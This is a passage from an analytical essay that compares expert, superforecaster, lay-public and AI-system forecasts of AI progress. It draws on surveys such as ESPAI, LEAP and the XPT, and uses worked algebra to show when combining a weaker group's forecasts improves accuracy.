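(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 40%

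Someone who thinks benchmarks would be beaten early in 80% of cases, whether human-level AI arrives early or late, should stay at 25%. The early and late camps disagree mostly about how likely benchmarks are to be beaten early in each case, and those probabilities can't be worked out from the benchmark results.

HLMI as ESPAI defines it also requires a machine that can do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. AI's early success in mathematics doesn't help it wire a house any sooner, which the 2023 respondents expected in 2040. But they didn't expect physical work to come last. They expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem in 2050, three years after HLMI itself. The two dates don't strictly conflict, since a machine could outdo every human mathematician without solving a problem that they had all failed to solve. Still, it would be odd for a forecast built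 up from individual tasks to put HLMI before the hardest task. The 2047 date probably wasn't built that way, so nobody can correct it by substituting the actual dates for mathematics.

The early results are more relevant to LEAP's definition of AGI, which requires no physical skill and which experts gave a median date of 2050. Within a year of giving that date, those experts underestimated AI in mathematics and coding, two of the main kinds of non-physical work. A computer can check answers in both fields, but most professional jobs include work that a computer can't check.

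AI companies' revenue also grew faster than forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the leading companies' revenue rose about 4.8-fold during 2025, while many of the respondents, who were more bullish than almost anyone, had expected it to double or triple. Revenue is the best available check on whether AI's usefulness is lagging behind its test scores, because customers pay for work that benchmarks measure badly. Its growth is therefore some evidence against the view that only the scores are improving faster than expected. However, this is evidence about AI as a product, and a tool can sell very well long before it can do a whole job alone.

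## What lay judgment adds to a forecast

Experts underestimated much of AI's recent progress, but that doesn't mean the public would have done better. A less accurate forecaster can still improve a more accurate one's forecast if the two make different mistakes. The value of lay judgment therefore depends on how accurate it is and how much its errors overlap with the experts'.

### The public in the XPT

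Bridget Williams explains that the organisers of the XPT also put some of its questions to a sample of college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions with known answers, these graduates scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which is the distance from the middle of the field to the 3rd percentile. The most and least accurate groups inside the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

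Unequal conditions may explain some of the gap. The participants had four months, worked in teams and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*), while the graduates only answered a survey.

The score is also a poor measure of the public's judgment of AI, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects. Many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and on those the individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. People do badly on such questions when they expect too much to happen, whereas on AI the participants expected too little. The institute's summary gives results on four AI questions for superforecasters and experts but not for the public, so we can't assume that the gap of 1.82 applies to AI.

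A separate part of the project found that lay probabilities can be unstable. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, describes a survey of several hundred people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Their median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Karger's first reaction was that "we could have just asked random people on the internet". The team then showed the same people the true odds of eight to ten unlikely events, and their median fell to one in 30 million. When the team removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest that remained.

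These respondents seem to have meant "very unlikely" rather than any particular number. The 2% looked like independent support for the professionals' estimates only because of how the team had asked the question. Reference odds can also help people estimate small risks, though there is no known figure for checking their estimates of human-level AI. Karger's interviewer first put the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about one person in 300,000, she revised it to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000.

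### Lay crowds against AI systems

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with people on questions about future events, such as economic statistics and political developments. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that leading models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median forecast of the public, meaning people with little or no forecasting experience. The superforecasters' median was significantly better than the models'. The public's median ranked second at the time but had dropped to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses.

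Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

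Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. The institute has to extrapolate from them, and it accepts that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. More recent human forecasts give a similar result, however. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus by an average of 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual system.

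Regardless of which forecasters are most accurate, an organisation no longer needs a lay crowd to get a cheap forecast of ordinary events. To add to a forecast, the public would have to contribute something that neither experts nor AI systems already know.

### LEAP's public sample

LEAP puts the same questions about AI to experts and the public. Its organisers recruited the public mainly from their own earlier studies on CloudResearch Connect, another platform for paid studies. They first invited about 2,600 people who had been especially engaged in demanding multi-week projects. They then sought out Republicans over 50 and people with no education beyond high school, because too few from these groups had responded. About 1,400 people took part, and the organisers weighted their answers to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party.

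The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. Members of the public earned $8 per survey and experts about $167, and accurate forecasters could also win prizes. The public participants were probably more careful than the average poll respondent, and the weighting can't remove that difference.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that the public expected slower progress than experts on most questions:

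| Forecast from 2025 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by 2030 (median) | 75% | 50% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 (median) | 18% | 10% |
| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" (average) | 32% | 22% |
| Share of the panel that will call progress to 2030 "rapid" (average) | 23% | 26% |

The last row is the exception, with the public at 26% and the experts at 23%. This may not mean that the public was bolder. Respondents had to divide 100% among three scenarios, so someone with no opinion might give each 33%, and the public's figure is slightly closer to that.

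The two groups' forecasts also overlap a great deal, and many members of the public expect faster progress than many experts do. On questions that clearly measure AI's abilities or effects, a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

To test whether careless or confused answers had produced the public's slower forecasts, the organisers compared members of the public who had been accurate in other studies with those who had been inaccurate. Neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. Carelessness or confusion is therefore an unlikely explanation, and selecting the most accurate lay forecasters wouldn't have brought the public's forecasts into line with the experts'.

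### How a crowd can beat its members

People often credit crowds with a wisdom that their members lack. For squared errors, the effect follows from simple algebra. If n people make forecasts x₁ to xₙ, with an average of c, and the true value is θ, then:

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the crowd's mean answer equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. If xᵢ is one person's answer, c the mean answer and θ the true value, that person's error is xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ). Squaring this and averaging over everyone gives the variance, plus the crowd's squared error, plus 2(c − θ) times the average of (xᵢ − c). That average is zero because the gaps above and below the mean cancel.

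Suppose three people predict that an AI system will score 20%, 35% and 50% on a test, and it scores 40%. Their squared errors are 400, 25 and 100, an average of 175. Their mean forecast is 35%, and the individual forecasts differ from it by an average squared gap of 150. The mean forecast's squared error is 175 − 150 = 25, which matches its miss of five points.

The spread can't be negative, so by this measure a crowd's average forecast is never worse than its typical member, though it can easily be worse than its best member. Adding a more diverse forecast helps only if it raises the spread by more than it raises the average squared error. If a fourth person predicts 100%, the spread rises from 150 to 905, but the average squared error rises from 175 to 1,031, so the crowd's own squared error rises from 25 to 127.

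Wilson compares teams of AI forecasting systems with the professional forecasters on Metaculus, using a scale on which 0 means equal performance. The team of the ten best systems scored −0.26, and the team of all 274 scored −12.08. Every team of 30 or more systems did worse than the team of ten.

Discussion improves a crowd's forecast only if it moves the average closer to the truth, for example because someone shares a fact that the others had missed. If the three people talk and all settle on 35%, their average squared error falls from 175 to 25, but the spread falls from 150 to zero, so the crowd's error stays at 25. Good Judgment cites experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals, so discussion can help. But it doesn't always produce agreement. During the XPT, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew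 by 35%, according to Hadshar, although only nine experts answered.

Crowds can forecast well in practice. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though forecasts on some of the most consequential subjects were systematically biased. However, users of these platforms choose what to forecast, unlike respondents to a poll about AI.

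### How much weight a weaker group deserves

The equation for the crowd treats everyone alike. Someone combining an expert forecast with a lay one can give them different weights. Let a be the typical size of the experts' error, b the typical size of the public's, and r the correlation between the two. If the public gets a weight of w and the experts get the rest, the variance of the combined error is:

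(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

The weight that makes this smallest is:

w = (a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

The top of the fraction is positive only if r is less than a/b. Adding the weaker group therefore helps only if the correlation between the errors is below the ratio of their sizes. Suppose that the experts' typical error is 1 and the public's is 1.5, so the ratio is 0.67:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the public | Cut in error variance |
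|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0 | None |

A 13% cut in variance makes the typical error about 7% smaller, a modest gain that requires weighting the two groups roughly correctly. With equal weights and a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1.04, slightly higher than the experts' 1 on their own.

The same rule applies to AI forecasters. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was given. Forecasts that follow market prices so closely can hardly improve on them.

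All of this assumes that neither group leans in one direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* makes the same point about the wisdom of crowds, which in its usual form needs independent and unbiased judgments. The table below keeps the weight of 0.23 and the correlation of 0.3, and adds different biases. Each figure is the variance plus the square of the combined bias, so lower is better:

| Bias | Experts alone | Experts and public |
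|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Both one unit too slow | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Experts one unit too slow, public two | 2.00 | 2.39 |
| Experts one unit too slow, public one unit too fast | 2.00 | 1.15 |

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities look most like the third case. Todd scored predictions against 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and AI experts by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as things they expected within six months took between six and 18. In spring 2026, LEAP's three groups gave almost the same forecasts for how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, and all of them now look low. Adding the public's forecasts to the experts' would have made them worse.

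The fourth case is more favourable to the public, and forecasts of human-level AI might be an example. In the 2018 GovAI survey, the public gave much earlier dates than researchers did. If the researchers' dates were too late and the public's too early, a mixture of the two would have been more accurate than the researchers' dates alone.

### Was the public of 2018 wiser than the experts?

Members of the public surveyed by GovAI gave machines about even odds of beating the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028, while researchers asked about a similar target in 2019 put the date at 2060. AI then improved faster than the researchers expected, but this does not necessarily mean that the public had seen something specialists missed.

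The public's forecast may well turn out to be better than the researchers'. The public gave a 70% chance of such machines by 2038, while researchers in 2019 gave about 10%. Under the Brier score, the forecast closer to the true probability has the better expected score, so the public's forecast is the better bet for anyone who now puts the chance above 40%, halfway between the two. Researchers have since moved close to that point. ESPAI's 2023 forecast gave a 20% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies roughly a third by 2038, and it was for a harder target.

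The public's date also compares well with those of skilled forecasters. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", and experts gave 2046. To qualify, the AI would need to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems and learn an old Atari game. By late 2026, the leading models were doing far harder programming than that.

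An accurate forecast isn't always informative. If people would have said "about ten years" whatever the state of AI, we learn nothing about AI from their answer, even if human-level AI arrives in ten years.

Several findings suggest that people tend to expect technology to arrive soon. In Pew's 2010 poll, 71% of Americans expected a cure for cancer by 2050. GovAI's respondents also seem to have paid little attention to which machine they were asked about, since people in the 2017 pilot gave lower probabilities than those in the main survey for a machine that was, if anything, easier to build. In 2023, when the Sentience Institute asked about AGI and human-level AI without defining them, Americans expected AGI in two years and human-level AI in five.

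The public's answers to concrete questions are the strongest evidence that its early dates for human-level AI didn't come from insight. People who had understood how fast AI would improve should also have predicted high test scores and that AI would complete long tasks. LEAP's public instead expected slower progress than experts did, and predicted that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks in 2037. The LEAP panel is a different sample from a later year, so its answers can't prove what GovAI's respondents were thinking. But nothing suggests that the public's early dates came from a detailed view of how AI would develop.

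Some of the public's optimism is a response to events rather than habit, though. The Sentience Institute found that respondents in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, expected sentient AI significantly sooner than respondents in 2021 had. But in 2018, most people had no comparable product to respond to.

Skilled forecasters can also be inconsistent about human-level AI. In a survey after the XPT, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070, almost the same deadline. Those who answered gave a median chance of 13%, although many of them had put "advanced AI" at 2060. The definitions differ, but the answers are still hard to reconcile. A single number about AGI is therefore weak evidence of what anyone believes, including members of the public.

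The public's 2018 forecast could still have been useful without being insightful. Averaging its pooled date of 2026 with the 2061 that researchers gave in 2016 produces 2043 or 2044. That average will be closer to the truth than either date if human-level AI arrives between about 2035 and 2052, because the two errors would be in opposite directions and partly cancel. But nobody in 2018 could have known whether the researchers' date was too late or too early, and averaging in 2026 would have made their forecast worse if human-level AI were really a century away.

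### Adoption, reactions and people's own behaviour

Lay answers should be most useful where the public determines the outcome. For example, specialists are better placed to judge whether AI can diagnose an illness, but patients can say whether they would accept the diagnosis. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects depends mainly on how fast people and organisations change. If so, lay answers are directly relevant to forecasting those effects, though much less so to forecasting when a capable machine will first exist.

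Some evidence suggests that AI specialists and enthusiasts misjudge public opinion. Entrants to the AI 2025 forecasting survey predicted several benchmarks well, but they expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem to be more than three times what it was. A random sample of Americans would have shown the level of public concern by answering the question themselves, without having to predict the result.

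The public can contribute both as forecasters and as a source of data. LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the public's median answer was 10%. Few people know how much AI is used in other workplaces, so most would have relied on the organisers' background figure of 2%. The researchers who produced that figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Asking the same people how many hours they had used AI at work last week would draw on something they knew. Their answers would measure only current use, but forecasters need a good starting point, and the 2% figure may have been off by half.

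Experts could then combine such data with their own knowledge. Suppose they give a 60% chance that a reliable AI tutor will be on sale by 2030, and 25% of parents in a random sample say they would pay for one. The expected share of parents with an AI tutor is 15% (0.6 × 25%). Neither group could have produced this estimate alone. The parents' errors would also be mostly unrelated to the experts', which is when a weaker source helps the most. The main risk is that the 25% would probably be too high, because people often say they will buy things and then don't.

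LEAP's forecasts for AI companionship are a suitable test of whether the public can predict some outcomes better than experts. About 6% of adults say they use AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support or similar purposes, and the median expert expects 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. The actual figures will depend on how lonely people are, what they find embarrassing and what their friends do, and AI experts have no special knowledge of these. LEAP will eventually be able to compare the two groups' accuracy, but so far nobody has shown that the public predicts such outcomes better.

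Workers also know things about their own jobs that AI researchers don't. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, American workers were far less likely than the company's own staff to expect AI to be able to do most of their current work by 2030. The staff know more about what future models may do, but a nurse or a plumber knows more about how much of the working day involves lifting, improvising and calming people down. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, because Anthropic's employees do an unusual amount of the kind of work that AI does well.

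Even people's reports of their own behaviour need checking. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, fewer than half of Americans say they use AI products, but every week 99% use tools that contain AI, such as navigation apps and streaming services. Pollsters would get a better measure of how far AI has spread by asking about particular products than about "AI".
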